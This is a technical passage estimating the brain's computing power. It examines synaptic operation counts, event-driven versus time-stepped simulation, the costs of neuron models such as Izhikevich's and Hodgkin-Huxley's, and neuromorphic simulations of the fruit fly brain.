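In the simple model, a spike changes the receiving cell's voltage instantly. In a real synapse, neurotransmitter opens channels that let charged atoms through. The synaptic conductance, which measures how easily they pass, rises as the channels open and fades as they close. This timing affects whether inputs add up. If the response fades with a time constant of 10 milliseconds, a spike that arrived 5 milliseconds ago still has 61% of its effect, and one that arrived 50 milliseconds ago has less than 1%. A point neuron whose voltage leaks back towards rest already captures some of this through the neuron term of the formula, which leaves open what modelling the conductance would add.

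In his 2010 book *Ultra Low Power Bioelectronics*, the electrical engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar modelled each synapse as a second-order filter, which turns a brief pulse into a response that rises and then falls. He budgeted 40 FLOPs for the 20 milliseconds each response lasts. Carlsmith was not sure exactly how Sarpeshkar arrived at that number. Neither was Adam Marblestone, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, who supposed in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone, 2019-2020* that it came from the shape of the response over time. The 40 FLOPs could be one multiplication and one addition at each of 20 one-millisecond steps.

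If that is right, most of the work is unnecessary. The responses to different spikes simply add together, so synapses with the same time course can share one filter. A program needs two numbers per neuron, h and g, and updates them at every time step:

h ← b·h + (sum of the weights of spikes that have just arrived)

g ← a·g + h

Here a and b are constants below 1. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.6, a single spike of weight 1 gives g the values 1, 1.5, 1.71, 1.76 and 1.71 in successive steps, and g then keeps falling. This response is second-order, and g exactly equals the sum of the separate responses to each spike. Each spike requires one addition, and the filter requires three more FLOPs per neuron per step, however many spikes arrive.

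Sarpeshkar's inputs imply about 2,400 synapses per neuron and 12,000 synaptic events per neuron per second. Filtering each event separately, at 40 FLOPs per event, takes 480,000 FLOP/s per neuron. The shared filter, updated every millisecond, takes 12,000 + 3,000 = 15,000 FLOP/s, which is 32 times less. This factor falls to about 18 at 1 Hz and to between 5 and 6 at 0.2 Hz, because the shared filter still updates every millisecond but handles fewer events. In the formula, the shared filter's operations belong in the neuron term rather than in c.

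Synapses with different time courses cannot share a filter, although a handful of types might cover most synapses. Sharing is also limited because synapses on distant parts of a dendrite affect the cell body differently. Marblestone accepted that a model that neglects the shape gets the wrong output, but he doubted that a program needs the exact shape or has to recompute it every time. He expected that modellers could simplify the 40-FLOP calculation or drop it. Eliasmith's simulations do include this step. They weight each incoming spike, pass it through a synaptic filter and add the result to the cell's input.

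### NMDA receptors

Simple addition also fails at NMDA receptors, a common type of receptor for the neurotransmitter glutamate. Their channels pass much current only if glutamate has bound and the voltage nearby is already raised. A spike's effect therefore depends on recent activity at other synapses, so a fixed weight can't describe it.

The voltage dependence of NMDA receptors adds little computation in a point neuron, because the whole cell has one voltage. The program can sum the NMDA conductance across synapses with a shared filter and multiply the total by a voltage-dependent factor once per time step. A synapse with both NMDA and faster receptors needs a second addition per spike, because the two responses have different time courses.

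Voltage varies from place to place in a dendrite, and a model may need to track many local voltages. Druckmann pointed to work by David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London, who trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed model of one neuron. Once the detailed model included NMDA currents, the network needed seven layers to match it. This is evidence that the neuron's overall response to its inputs is complex, but not that each synaptic event needs many operations of its own. Including this complexity in both c and the operations estimated for dendrites would count it twice.

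### Sarpeshkar's lower bound

Sarpeshkar's full calculation uses 240 trillion synapses, an average rate of 5 Hz, the 40 FLOPs for filtering and another 10 for learning:

2.4 × 10^14 synapses × 5 Hz × (40 + 10) FLOPs = 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

Filtering accounts for 4.8 × 10^16 of this and learning for the rest. He presented the result as a lower bound, but the firing rate and the 40 FLOPs for filtering each event both look high. The calculation assumes 1.2 × 10^15 synaptic events per second. Those events alone would use about three quarters of the brain's energy, according to the figures derived from Lennie's budget, leaving only a quarter for everything else, including axons and resting voltages. At 1 Hz the total falls to 1.2 × 10^16. Also replacing the 40 FLOPs with one addition and a shared filter, while leaving the allowance for learning unchanged, lowers it to about 3 × 10^15, a twentieth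 of the original.

The brain's energy efficiency may not be separate support for the higher figure, because the obvious way to calculate it is to divide the brain's power by an estimate of its FLOP/s. Sarpeshkar (2012), in *Ultra Low-Power Biomedical and Bio-Inspired Systems*, put the efficiency at about 0.2 femtojoules (2 × 10^-16 joules) per FLOP. Multiplying that by 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s gives 12 watts, close to the 13 watts that ATP supplies to the brain, but the agreement is automatic if the efficiency was calculated this way.

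### Why the range goes up to 100

Carlsmith chose 100 to cover Sarpeshkar's 40 FLOPs and leave a margin for things he might have missed, such as more elaborate control of random release. By his account, then, more than half of the upper figure is margin. The known complications suggest an even larger share. One addition for the weight, about one FLOP for random release and one addition for a second receptor type make c about 3, with the filters counted under neurons. The rest of the 100 allows for mechanisms that nobody has shown to be necessary.

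If synapses handle 4 × 10^13 to 2 × 10^14 events per second, synaptic transmission requires 1.2 × 10^14 to 6 × 10^14 FLOP/s at 3 operations per event, and 4 × 10^15 to 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s at 100 operations per event.

Marblestone told Open Philanthropy that he was fairly comfortable with 1 operation per spike at a synapse as a low estimate and 100 as a high one, but his best guess was 10 to 100. He could imagine a spike's effect depending on the mix of other chemicals present, the synapse's recent spikes, the concentrations of various ions and the time since a spike last travelled back up the dendrite. The synapse would then behave like a small machine with dozens of possible states.

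Such a machine might need little arithmetic. Sixty-four states fit in 6 bits, and a program could look up the next state in a table, which uses memory and data transfer more than FLOPs. Marblestone also noted that slow influences on a synapse add little, because the program seldom has to recompute them. With so few spikes, though, this is true only of influences that need updating much less often than once a second. At a synapse that receives one spike a second, a 50-FLOP update every second adds 50 FLOPs per spike, while the same update every 100 seconds adds half a FLOP.

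Marblestone thought it would be very strange if a synapse needed thousands of FLOPs per spike, since it has room for only so many mechanisms and each of them is noisy. This seems to be the best argument against a very high c, but it rests on plausibility. He conceded that better instruments might reveal faster or more complicated processes at synapses than anyone can now measure.

Druckmann made that point more strongly. On the burden of proof, he tended to side with those who say that if a complication did matter, nobody could currently tell. Experimenters often give animals simple choices between two options, which a few crude model neurons can reproduce, so success on those tasks is weak evidence of what harder ones require. He also thought that his field had largely given up on detailed models of single neurons because they were hard to constrain with data, rather than because anyone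 had shown the details to be irrelevant.

Eliasmith starts with simple models and adds detail only when they fail. His simulation Spaun has six and a half million model neurons. It recognises patterns, controls a simulated arm, and reproduces some of the firing statistics of real brains. He told Open Philanthropy that this success would be much less likely if the brain did these tasks through mechanisms that his models omit. Druckmann's objection to simple tasks applies here too, and Eliasmith accepts that nobody is close to testing such models at the scale of a human brain.

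The two disagree more about how much anyone can know now than about the final number. Druckmann told Open Philanthropy that he would be extremely surprised if working models of human intelligence contained much molecular detail. He expected them to look like giant networks of simple artificial neurons, because a model can produce the same non-linear effects more efficiently by other means. On that view, a complicated synapse might require additional simple units elsewhere in the network, but each connection would still require only an operation or two.

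## Must a synapse be updated at every time step or only when a spike arrives?

The estimates so far count c operations per synapse each time a spike arrives and none in between. Carlsmith calls this the "sparse FLOPs assumption". Some brain simulations and published estimates instead divide time into short steps and use c operations per synapse at every step, whether or not a spike arrives. With the same number of synapses and the same c, the total is at least a thousand times higher.

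### Two ways of counting

Event-driven accounting multiplies the number of synapses by the spike rate and the cost per event:

C_event = S·r·c

Time-stepped accounting puts the number of steps per second, 1/Δt, in place of the spike rate:

C_step = S·c/Δt

Dividing the second by the first cancels S and c and leaves

C_step / C_event = 1/(r·Δt).

The product r·Δt is the average number of spikes that reach a synapse in one step. At 1 Hz with 1-millisecond steps, it is 0.001, so no spike arrives in about 999 of every 1,000 steps. The table uses 2 × 10^14 synapses and one FLOP per event or step.

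| r | Δt | Event-driven (FLOP/s) | Time-stepped (FLOP/s) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Hz | 1 ms | 2 × 10^14 | 2 × 10^17 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 Hz | 1 ms | 2 × 10^13 | 2 × 10^17 | 10,000 |
| 1 Hz | 0.1 ms | 2 × 10^14 | 2 × 10^18 | 10,000 |
| 0.1 Hz | 0.1 ms | 2 × 10^13 | 2 × 10^18 | 100,000 |

The time-stepped total doesn't depend on the firing rate, so the evidence about silent cells and energy budgets doesn't affect it. The choice between the two update rules affects the estimate more than the tenfold uncertainty in S or the hundredfold uncertainty in c.

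### Skipping ahead between spikes

If a synapse has a fixed weight and no other state, nothing happens to it between spikes, and a program that ignores it in the meantime loses nothing. Some synapse models do have a state that changes by itself, such as the conductance left over from the last spike. If that state x decays exponentially with time constant τ, one formula gives its value at any later time:

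x(t) = x(t₀)·e^(−(t − t₀)/τ)

Suppose τ is 20 milliseconds and each spike adds 0.1 to x. Brette, Rudolph and colleagues use these values for the voltage of a simple neuron in *Simulation of networks of spiking neurons*, but the arithmetic is the same for a synapse. A spike arrives when x is zero and raises it to 0.1. The next spike arrives 30 milliseconds later, when x has fallen to 0.1 × e^(−1.5) = 0.022, and raises it to 0.122. A program that steps through every millisecond would multiply x by 0.951 thirty times and get the same number. Computing an exponential takes several FLOPs, but when spikes arrive at 1 Hz, it replaces about a thousand multiplications.

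The formula also covers a supply of neurotransmitter that a spike depletes and that then refills exponentially, with x as the amount still missing.

### One conductance per neuron

A synapse's conductance affects the receiving neuron's voltage for as long as it lasts, so the program needs its value at every time step until it fades, not only when the next spike arrives. With thousands of synapses on each neuron, this seems to bring back the computation that updating only when a spike arrives would save.

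The shared filter described earlier avoids this by pooling synapses that have the same time constant. Brette and colleagues show that when conductances decay exponentially, n equations for n synapses are equivalent to a single equation for their total conductance.

Decaying 2 × 10^14 conductances separately every millisecond takes 2 × 10^17 multiplications a second. Decaying one total conductance for each of 10^11 neurons instead takes 10^14 multiplications a second, which count towards the neuron term.

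Pooling requires the decay to be linear and each spike to add a fixed amount. A synapse that saturates breaks the second condition, because a second spike adds less if the effect of the first has not yet worn off. The program must then store a separate value for that synapse, though it may still be able to skip the time steps between spikes. Brette and colleagues also list NMDA receptors as an exception. The shortcut described earlier for these receptors in a point neuron fails if they saturate.

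### Synapses that need attention between spikes

Event-driven accounting fails when a connection changes between spikes in a way that no formula can calculate in one step when the next spike arrives. The clearest case is a cell that signals without spiking. Photoreceptors, the light-sensitive cells of the retina, release neurotransmitter in continuously varying amounts, so there are no separate events to count. Gap junctions, through which current passes directly from one cell to another, raise the same problem. Brette and colleagues leave such interactions out of their formulas for counting operations and warn that these interactions can require far more operations.

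Even a few such connections could matter. A connection that must be updated every millisecond needs as many updates as a thousand synapses that each receive one spike a second. If one connection in a thousand were of this kind, the total number of updates would roughly double. If synapses received spikes at only 0.1 Hz, one in ten thousand would be enough to double it. Signals that change slowly add fewer updates because the program can update them less often.

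Learning can also complicate event-driven updating. In many models, the change in a synapse's strength depends only on when the two neurons spike, which suits event-driven updating. In others, it also depends on the receiving neuron's voltage at every moment. In *Event-based update of synapses in voltage-based learning rules*, Stapmanns, Hahne and colleagues (2020) tried to make such models event-driven by having each neuron store its voltage history. When a spike arrives, the synapse reads the history since the previous spike and updates its strength accordingly.

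This alone saves less than it appears to. For a neuron with 10,000 incoming synapses, simulated for one second in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, updating every synapse at every step takes 10,000 × 10,000 = 10^8 small calculations of weight change. With a stored history, the program visits each synapse only when a spike arrives, but it still has to do all 10^8 calculations, in batches. Counting only the spikes would therefore badly understate the work.

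For some learning rules, the neuron can process its voltage history once for all its synapses, which reduces the 10^8 calculations to 10^4. But the neuron then has to revise a compressed record at every incoming spike, and if the spikes arrive at scattered times, there may be almost as many revisions as there were calculations originally. Each revision usually takes less computation, though, and in Stapmanns and colleagues' tests both event-driven versions ran much faster than time-stepping. So voltage-dependent learning makes the event-driven count less reliable, but it doesn't show that the full time-stepped count is necessary.

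### Clocks for neurons, events for synapses

Skipping ahead works less well for neurons than for synapses, because neurons receive spikes far more often. *Event-driven eligibility propagation in large sparse networks* (Korcsak-Gorzo, Espinoza Valverde and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a firing rate of 3 Hz and steps of 0.1 milliseconds. About 3,000 steps pass between two spikes at the same synapse, but a neuron with 10,000 synapses receives a spike every 0.03 milliseconds, or about three per step. Updating the neuron at every spike would therefore take more work than updating it at every step.

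A purely event-driven program also has to predict when each neuron will fire next, revise the prediction whenever another input arrives, and keep the upcoming events in time order. It needs an explicit solution of the neuron's equations, which detailed models such as Hodgkin and Huxley's don't have.

Most simulators therefore use a hybrid scheme, which repeats three operations:

1. At each tick of the clock, the program updates every neuron's voltage and pooled conductance.
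2. It checks which voltages have crossed the threshold.
3. For each neuron that has fired, it adds the weights of that neuron's outgoing synapses to the totals of the receiving cells, and it leaves all other synapses alone.

Real spikes take time to travel, so the program usually holds each one in a buffer until it is due to arrive. This adds a little work per event but none for idle synapses.

Brette and colleagues write the computation needed for such a simulation as the number of neurons times the computation per update, divided by the time step, plus the number of spikes delivered times the computation per delivery. In the symbols used here, that is N·k/Δt + S·r·c, the formula for C without learning. The formula therefore describes how simulators such as NEST and Brian already work. Carlsmith gives another example, a 2009 cortical simulation by Rajagopal Ananthanarayanan and colleagues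 that updated neurons at every time step and synapses only when a spike arrived.

With 10,000 synapses per neuron, a firing rate of 1 Hz and time steps of 0.1 milliseconds, each neuron in the hybrid scheme receives an average of one spike per step. Updating a neuron usually takes more operations than delivering a spike, so Brette and colleagues expect neuron updates to take more computation in total than spike delivery.

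### Sandberg and Bostrom's 10^18

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for brain emulation, published by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, contains an influential time-stepped estimate. For a "spiking neural network", it lists 10^11 neurons, 10^15 connections, 10 FLOPs per entity, 1,000 steps per second and a total of 10^18 FLOP/s.

These inputs do not give that total. Multiplying the connections by the other two numbers gives

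10^15 × 10 × 10^3 = 10^19 FLOP/s,

as Carlsmith points out in a note. Using the neurons instead gives 10^15. The row above, for a model of neuron populations, has no such problem, since 10^13 connections, 1 FLOP and 100 steps do give the listed 10^15. A total of 10^18 would follow from 1 FLOP per connection instead of 10, or from 10^14 connections, so one of the entries may be a slip. AI Impacts repeats the 10^18 without mentioning the mismatch.

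The time-stepping matters more than the missing factor of ten. Elsewhere in the roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom quote Brette and colleagues' cost formula, which charges for a synapse only when a spike passes through it. With their own inputs and a rate of 1 Hz, that formula gives

10^15 × 1 × 10 + 10^11 × 10 × 10^3 = 1.1 × 10^16 FLOP/s,

about 90 times less than the listed total and 900 times less than the product of the inputs. With 2 × 10^14 synapses, which fits the direct counts better, it gives 3 × 10^15.

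Extra state variables don't by themselves require updating a synapse at every time step. Sandberg and Bostrom could cite such variables to defend the higher count, since they allow four for each connection and think models with only a weight are very likely too simple. But if a variable decays or recovers exponentially, a simulation can update it when the next spike arrives. Only variables that interact continuously with the rest of the cell would justify the higher count.

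They estimated that a million dollars would buy 10^15 FLOP/s in 2008 if prices followed the supercomputer trend, or in 2023 if they followed the trend for ordinary computers. For 10^18 FLOP/s, the dates were 2019 and 2042. Time-stepping raises the estimate a thousandfold at a firing rate of 1 Hz, which delays the forecast date by 11 to 19 years.

### How short the steps have to be

Time-stepped totals also depend on the step size, which has little to do with the brain. Hansel, Mato and colleagues (1998), in *On Numerical Simulations of Integrate-and-Fire Neural Networks*, found that standard methods need very small steps to correctly reproduce how large networks of simple neurons synchronise. If every synapse is updated at every step, shortening the step from 1 millisecond to 0.01 milliseconds multiplies the estimate of the brain's computing power by a hundred. In the hybrid scheme, the same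 change multiplies only the neuron term.

Shelley and Tao (2001), in *Efficient and Accurate Time-Stepping Schemes for Integrate-and-Fire Neuronal Networks*, traced an error in time-stepped simulations to neurons that fire partway through a step. A simple program resets the neuron's voltage at the end of the step, slightly too late. The resulting error is proportional to the length of the step, however accurate the method is otherwise. To fix this, they estimate the time of the spike from the voltages before and after it, then correct the voltage as if the reset had happened at that time.

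Shelley and Tao tested this on a ring of 128 neurons for one simulated second. To get the voltages right to six digits, a first-order method, whose error shrinks only in proportion to the step, needed steps of a billionth of a second. A corrected second-order method needed steps of 0.01 milliseconds, and a corrected fourth-order method needed steps of only 0.5 milliseconds. The fourth-order method does more work per step, but only about twice as much in the most computationally demanding part. It reaches its full accuracy only if the conductance rises smoothly after each spike, as it did in the curves they chose.

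Six digits is also a much stricter standard than performing a task. *Simulation of networks of spiking neurons* describes a network of 225 neurons in which changing the time resolution delayed, cancelled or created moments when most cells fired together. When synapses changed strength with learning, the errors accumulated. For example, if three inputs arrive in one time step and the neuron fires, the program may strengthen all three synapses, even if with exact timing the neuron would fire before the third input and that synapse should weaken.

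Korcsak-Gorzo and colleagues found such differences less harmful when they trained the same network with time-stepped and with event-driven learning. At first the two versions agreed almost to the limit of the computer's numerical precision, but they drifted apart as tiny rounding differences added or removed single spikes. Both still learned the tasks about equally well. The tasks were small, so this is weak evidence about a whole brain, but it suggests that a model can get individual spikes wrong and still perform its task.

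Even the hybrid scheme can miss a spike if the program compares the voltage with the threshold only at the end of each step, because the voltage may rise above the threshold and fall back before the check (*Perfect spike detection via time reversal*, 2017). Shorter steps and better methods for detecting crossings make such misses rarer.

### Wasted zeros and event-driven chips

Ordinary AI hardware works more like the time-stepped rule. It is fastest at multiplying large, regular tables of numbers, and it usually performs the multiplications even when one of the numbers is zero. Carlsmith regards this as an engineering problem rather than a fact about what the brain's tasks require, and he notes that some newer chips skip the zeros. This doesn't affect his estimate of how many operations are enough, but it matters for running a brain model on a particular machine. If a chip does regular arithmetic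 100 times faster than scattered additions, a program that avoids 999 of every 1,000 operations will finish only ten times sooner.

Researchers now have a complete wiring diagram of the fruit fly's brain, so simulations of it can show how much of the saving engineers can achieve in practice. Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, ran a model of about 140,000 neurons on 12 of Intel's Loihi 2 chips. Each chip has many small cores that store their own neurons and synapses and exchange spikes. The team combined synapses that link the same two cells, reducing some 50 million synapses to 15 million connections, and gave each neuron a single pooled input variable. The chips ran the model orders of magnitude faster than conventional simulation, and the advantage grew as activity became sparser.

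*FPGAFly* (Ye, 2026) lists Loihi 2 as needing between 0.054 and 5.8 seconds to simulate one second, depending on how active the network is, while the Brian 2 simulator on an ordinary processor needs 4.4 to 14. These figures show that even among event-driven systems, speed depends heavily on the hardware and the number of spikes. They do not measure the gap between the two accounting rules, since Brian 2 also updates synapses only when spikes arrive.

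Ye simulated the fly's whole central nervous system, with 166,700 neurons and 25.6 million connections, on a single inexpensive FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can rewire. The chip updates every neuron each 0.1 milliseconds, or 1.7 × 10^9 updates a second. It has seven units that each need at least four clock cycles to process one synaptic event, and its clock runs at 80 million cycles a second, so it can handle at most 1.4 × 10^8 synaptic events a second. Updating every connection at every time step would take 2.6 × 10^11 updates a second, about 1,800 times that limit. The chip instead updates a connection only when a spike arrives, and it simulates 100 milliseconds of activity in 87 milliseconds on average while the model classifies images of handwritten digits.

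The main obstacle was memory rather than arithmetic. Storing the neurons' states off the chip would have required 6.7 times more data traffic than its memory connection could carry, so Ye compressed them to fit on the chip. Storing one record per spike, instead of one for each synapse the spike will reach, cut the remaining traffic by more than half without changing the results. The chip still falls behind real time when the network is busy enough. It takes 108 milliseconds to compute 100 milliseconds of activity when the input to the simulated eye is a completely white image.

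## What does it cost to compute when a neuron fires?

Synapses outnumber neurons by a thousand to one or more, but the neuron term, N·k/Δt, can still matter. As the simplest case of the formula showed, a thousand updates per neuron per second can make up for the difference in numbers. Carlsmith reports that Pearlmutter, however, expected the computation for deciding when neurons fire to be "in the noise" compared with the computation for synapses.

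### The break-even point

Neurons and synapses need equal amounts of computation when

N·k/Δt = S·r·c,

which gives a break-even cost for one neuron update of

k = (S/N)·r·c·Δt.

With 2 × 10^14 synapses and 10^11 neurons, each neuron has an average of 2,000 synapses. At 1 Hz, a neuron receives an average of two spikes in each 1-millisecond step. Adding them up takes two FLOPs, at one FLOP per spike (k = 2,000 × 1 × 1 × 0.001 = 2). Any neuron model that needs more than two FLOPs per step therefore takes more computation than the synapses.

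| Synapses per neuron | r (Hz) | c (FLOPs) | Break-even k for a 1 ms step (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 100 | 200 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 100 | 1,000 |

The last row uses the top of each of Carlsmith's ranges. The most detailed of the common point-neuron models needs 1,200 FLOPs per millisecond, which is still more than the figure in that row.

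Synapses do not necessarily take up a larger share of the computation in larger networks. *Beyond Low-Pass Dynamics* (2026), which adds up the energy use of small spiking networks, notes that neuron updates grow in proportion to N, the number of neurons, and synaptic work in proportion to N². That holds when every neuron can connect to every other. In a brain, each neuron has some thousands of synapses regardless of the total number of neurons, so neuron updates and synaptic work grow at about the same rate.

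### Four point-neuron models

Izhikevich (2004), in *Which Model to Use for Cortical Spiking Neurons?*, compared eleven neuron models by the operations they need per millisecond and by how many of 20 firing behaviours they can reproduce. Most published estimates of k go back to this paper. Izhikevich assumed Euler's method, the simplest way to solve the models' equations, which calculates how fast each variable is changing and extrapolates in a straight line to the next time step.

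The cheapest spiking model is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Its voltage V, measured from rest, follows

τ·dV/dt = R·I − V,

where I is the input current, R the membrane's resistance and τ the time constant of the leak. When V reaches a threshold, the program records a spike and resets V. One update takes four FLOPs and a comparison with the threshold. The model reproduces only three of the 20 behaviours: it fires steadily under steady input, it fires faster when the input is stronger, and it sums inputs that arrive close together. It can't fire in bursts. Nor can it gradually slow its firing under constant input, as the most common excitatory cells of the cortex do. Izhikevich concluded that modellers should avoid it "by all means" unless they want to prove mathematical results.

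Izhikevich's own model adds a squared term, which produces the sharp upstroke of a spike, and a recovery variable u, which pulls the voltage back down:

dv/dt = 0.04v² + 5v + 140 − u + I

du/dt = a(bv − u)

When v reaches 30 millivolts, the program sets v to a constant c and adds a constant d to u. Here c is a voltage, not the cost per synaptic event. With different values of a, b, c and d, the model reproduces all 20 behaviours. If the time step is 1 millisecond, the program can add each rate of change directly to the old value, which takes the following operations.

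| Calculation | Operations | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| v × v, then × 0.04 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 × v | 1 | 3 |
| Sum of v, 0.04v², 5v, 140, −u and I | 5 | 8 |
| b × v, then − u | 2 | 10 |
| × a, then + u | 2 | 12 |
| Is v at least 30? | 1 | 13 |

The well-known figure of 13 FLOPs consists of 12 FLOPs and one comparison. Writing the voltage update as v(0.04v + 6) + 140 − u + I and combining the constants in the other equation reduces the 12 to 9.

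The adaptive exponential model, which Romain Brette and Wulfram Gerstner published in 2005, uses an exponential instead of a square:

C·dV/dt = −g(V − E) + g·D·exp((V − V_T)/D) − w + I

τ_w·dw/dt = a(V − E) − w

Here C is the membrane's capacitance, g the leak conductance, E the resting voltage, V_T the voltage at which a spike begins and D the sharpness of its onset. The variable w jumps at each spike and then decays, which slows the neuron's firing. Bossard, Bekri and Destexhe (2026) say in *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* that the exponential can match the measured onset of spikes better than a squared term can. If an exponential counts as 10 FLOPs, as Izhikevich assumes, an update takes about 25 operations.

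Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's model of 1952 describes the membrane channels that produce the spike:

C·dV/dt = −g_K·n⁴(V − E_K) − g_Na·m³h(V − E_Na) − g_L(V − E_L) + I

The three subtracted terms are currents of potassium, sodium and other ions. The variables n, m and h lie between 0 and 1 and describe how far the channels' gates are open. Each follows an equation of the form dx/dt = α(1 − x) − βx, where α and β are functions of the voltage that include an exponential. These equations produce the spike themselves, so the model needs no reset rule. Izhikevich writes that the model can show all 20 behaviours with suitable parameters, although the original values give a limited range. He gives 120 FLOPs per update without a breakdown, but counting the operations in the equations gives nearly the same number.

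| Part of the update | FLOPs |
|---|---|
| Six exponentials, at 10 each | 60 |
| Remaining arithmetic for the six α and β functions | 22 |
| Updating n, m and h, at 6 each | 18 |
| Three currents and the new voltage | 18 |
| Total | 118 |

Half of the total therefore depends on how many FLOPs an exponential is conventionally counted as. Bossard and colleagues use the same count for an exponential but count a division as four FLOPs, which would raise the total to 127. Izhikevich uses steps of 0.1 milliseconds because the model has to reproduce the spike's shape accurately, so it needs 1,200 FLOPs per millisecond.

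### From one neuron to 10^11

The table scales these models to the whole brain. It starts with a simpler unit that Carlsmith includes, the rectifier used in artificial neural networks, which outputs its total input if that is positive and zero otherwise. He counts it as one FLOP every 10 milliseconds. For the adaptive exponential model, the table uses steps of 0.1 milliseconds, which Korcsak-Gorzo and colleagues call typical. The last column gives the average firing rate at which 2 × 10^14 synapses would need as much computation as the neurons, assuming 3 FLOPs per event.

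| Model | Operations per step | Step (ms) | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons | Break-even rate (Hz) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectifier | 1 | 10 | 10^13 | 0.02 |
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 5 | 1 | 5 × 10^14 | 0.8 |
| Izhikevich | 13 | 1 | 1.3 × 10^15 | 2.2 |
| Adaptive exponential | 25 | 0.1 | 2.5 × 10^16 | 42 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 120 | 0.1 | 1.2 × 10^17 | 200 |

At the plausible firing rates of 0.2 to 1 Hz, synapses need more computation than neurons only if the neurons are modeled as rectifiers or, near 1 Hz, as integrate-and-fire units. With Izhikevich's model, the neurons need 2 to 11 times as much computation as the synapses.

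Carlsmith uses 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for firing decisions, the same range as for synaptic transmission, and treats Izhikevich's model as a decent default. He thinks a Hodgkin-Huxley model of every neuron would be more than the brain's tasks require. Dong Song, one of the experts he consulted, told him that the effects of the model's channels are highly redundant, so fewer equations could produce the same behaviour. Christiano argued that it is hard to name any function for which the Hodgkin-Huxley equations are a more useful building block than something simpler. Carlsmith points out that firing decisions could still take a lot of computation, because a neuron's response to its inputs could be complicated in some other way.

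### Comparing the models at equal accuracy

In Izhikevich's comparison, the Hodgkin-Huxley model needs 92 times as much computation as his own. A factor of ten comes from the time steps, which he chose separately for each model to give what he considered reasonable accuracy. Skocik and Long (2014), in *On the capabilities and computational costs of neuron models*, calculated the time steps needed for accurate solutions under three numerical methods. They agreed that the leaky integrate-and-fire model needs the least computation, but found that the Hodgkin-Huxley and Izhikevich models need similar amounts.

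In *How the Accuracy and Computational Cost of Spiking Neuron Simulation are Affected*, Valadez-Godínez, Sossa and Santiago-Montero (2017) published enough data to show where the disagreement comes from. They drove each model with a constant current that made it fire at about 70 Hz and compared the results with a reference run in steps of 0.0001 milliseconds. Their timing score is 1 when every spike falls within 2 milliseconds of its counterpart in the reference run, and averages 0 for random spikes. Over 100 milliseconds, Izhikevich's model with his own settings fired 9 times instead of 11 and scored 0.32. Leaky integrate-and-fire scored 0.06 at the same step length. They report no result for Hodgkin-Huxley using Euler's method with steps of 0.1 milliseconds, the setting used for the 1,200 FLOPs figure, but with steps of 0.01 milliseconds it scored 1.

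These are the fastest settings at which each model, as written above, scored 1:

| Model | Method | Step (ms) | Processor time for 100 ms of activity (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | Euler | 0.1 | 0.47 |
| Izhikevich | Fourth-order Runge-Kutta | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | Euler | 0.01 | 31 |

The Runge-Kutta method evaluates the equations four times per step and extrapolates from a weighted average. By this standard, Hodgkin-Huxley takes 14 times as much computation as Izhikevich's model. But Valadez-Godínez and colleagues also scored how closely the whole voltage curve matched the reference. Izhikevich's model needed steps of 0.01 milliseconds and 22 milliseconds of processor time to score 0.986 out of 1. Hodgkin-Huxley then takes only 1.4 times as much computation, which explains how they could conclude that the two models need about the same amount.

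Spike times are the better standard for estimating the brain's computing power, because other neurons respond to a neuron's spikes and not to the exact course of its voltage. The 14-fold gap is therefore more relevant than the 1.4-fold one, and Izhikevich's ranking still holds, but by a smaller margin. Scaled up to 10^11 neurons, however, the settings in the table need about 5 × 10^15, 6 × 10^16 and 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, which is 10 to 50 times his figures.

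That increase probably overstates what a brain model needs. Each reset introduces a small timing error, and a neuron firing steadily at 70 Hz accumulates these errors far faster than one firing once a second. Inexact solutions can also be good enough to perform tasks. Carlsmith notes that Eliasmith's simulations use leaky integrate-and-fire neurons with steps of 1 millisecond. *Critical synchronization and 1/f noise in inhibitory/excitatory rich-club neural networks*, however, describes how the activity of a network of Izhikevich neurons changed when Pauli and colleagues shortened the step from 1 to 0.1 milliseconds. They could recover the original overall activity by strengthening the synapses, which suggests that a network tuned for long steps may work as well as one tuned for short steps.

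Operation counts are also an imperfect guide to running time. Hodgkin and Huxley suggested storing the values of α and β in tables, which removes 82 of the 118 FLOPs counted above. In the tests by Valadez-Godínez and colleagues, this reduced processor time by only a quarter.

### How well simple models predict real spikes

Gerstner and Naud (2009) wrote in *How Good are Neuron Models?* that opinions diverge strongly on what makes a good neuron model. One way to test a model is to inject a fluctuating current into a living neuron, feed the same current to the model, and compare the spikes. A neuron doesn't respond identically to the same current each time, so researchers often score a model only on the spikes that the neuron produces reliably.

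Carlsmith collected results on how well models predict a neuron's spikes. In one that Gerstner and Naud reported, an integrate-and-fire model whose threshold moves after each spike predicted 59.6% of the spikes of a pyramidal cell and 81.6% of those of an interneuron, a cell that mostly inhibits its neighbours. In their 2012 review, Naud and Gerstner reported that the adaptive exponential model and a similar one predicted 60 to 82% of predictable spikes for pyramidal cells and 60 to 100% for fast-firing interneurons, which they called close to optimal. In a 2005 test, Brette and Gerstner predicted 96% of spikes to within 2 milliseconds, but the spikes came from a detailed computer model rather than a living cell. Druckmann doubts that such detailed models capture everything a neuron does.

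Most of these experiments inject the current into the cell body, which bypasses whatever the dendrites do to incoming signals. They show that a few equations can describe how a cell body turns current into spikes, but they do not show how thousands of synaptic inputs become that current. Many of the recordings also come from tissue slices, where the constant background activity of a living brain is almost absent.

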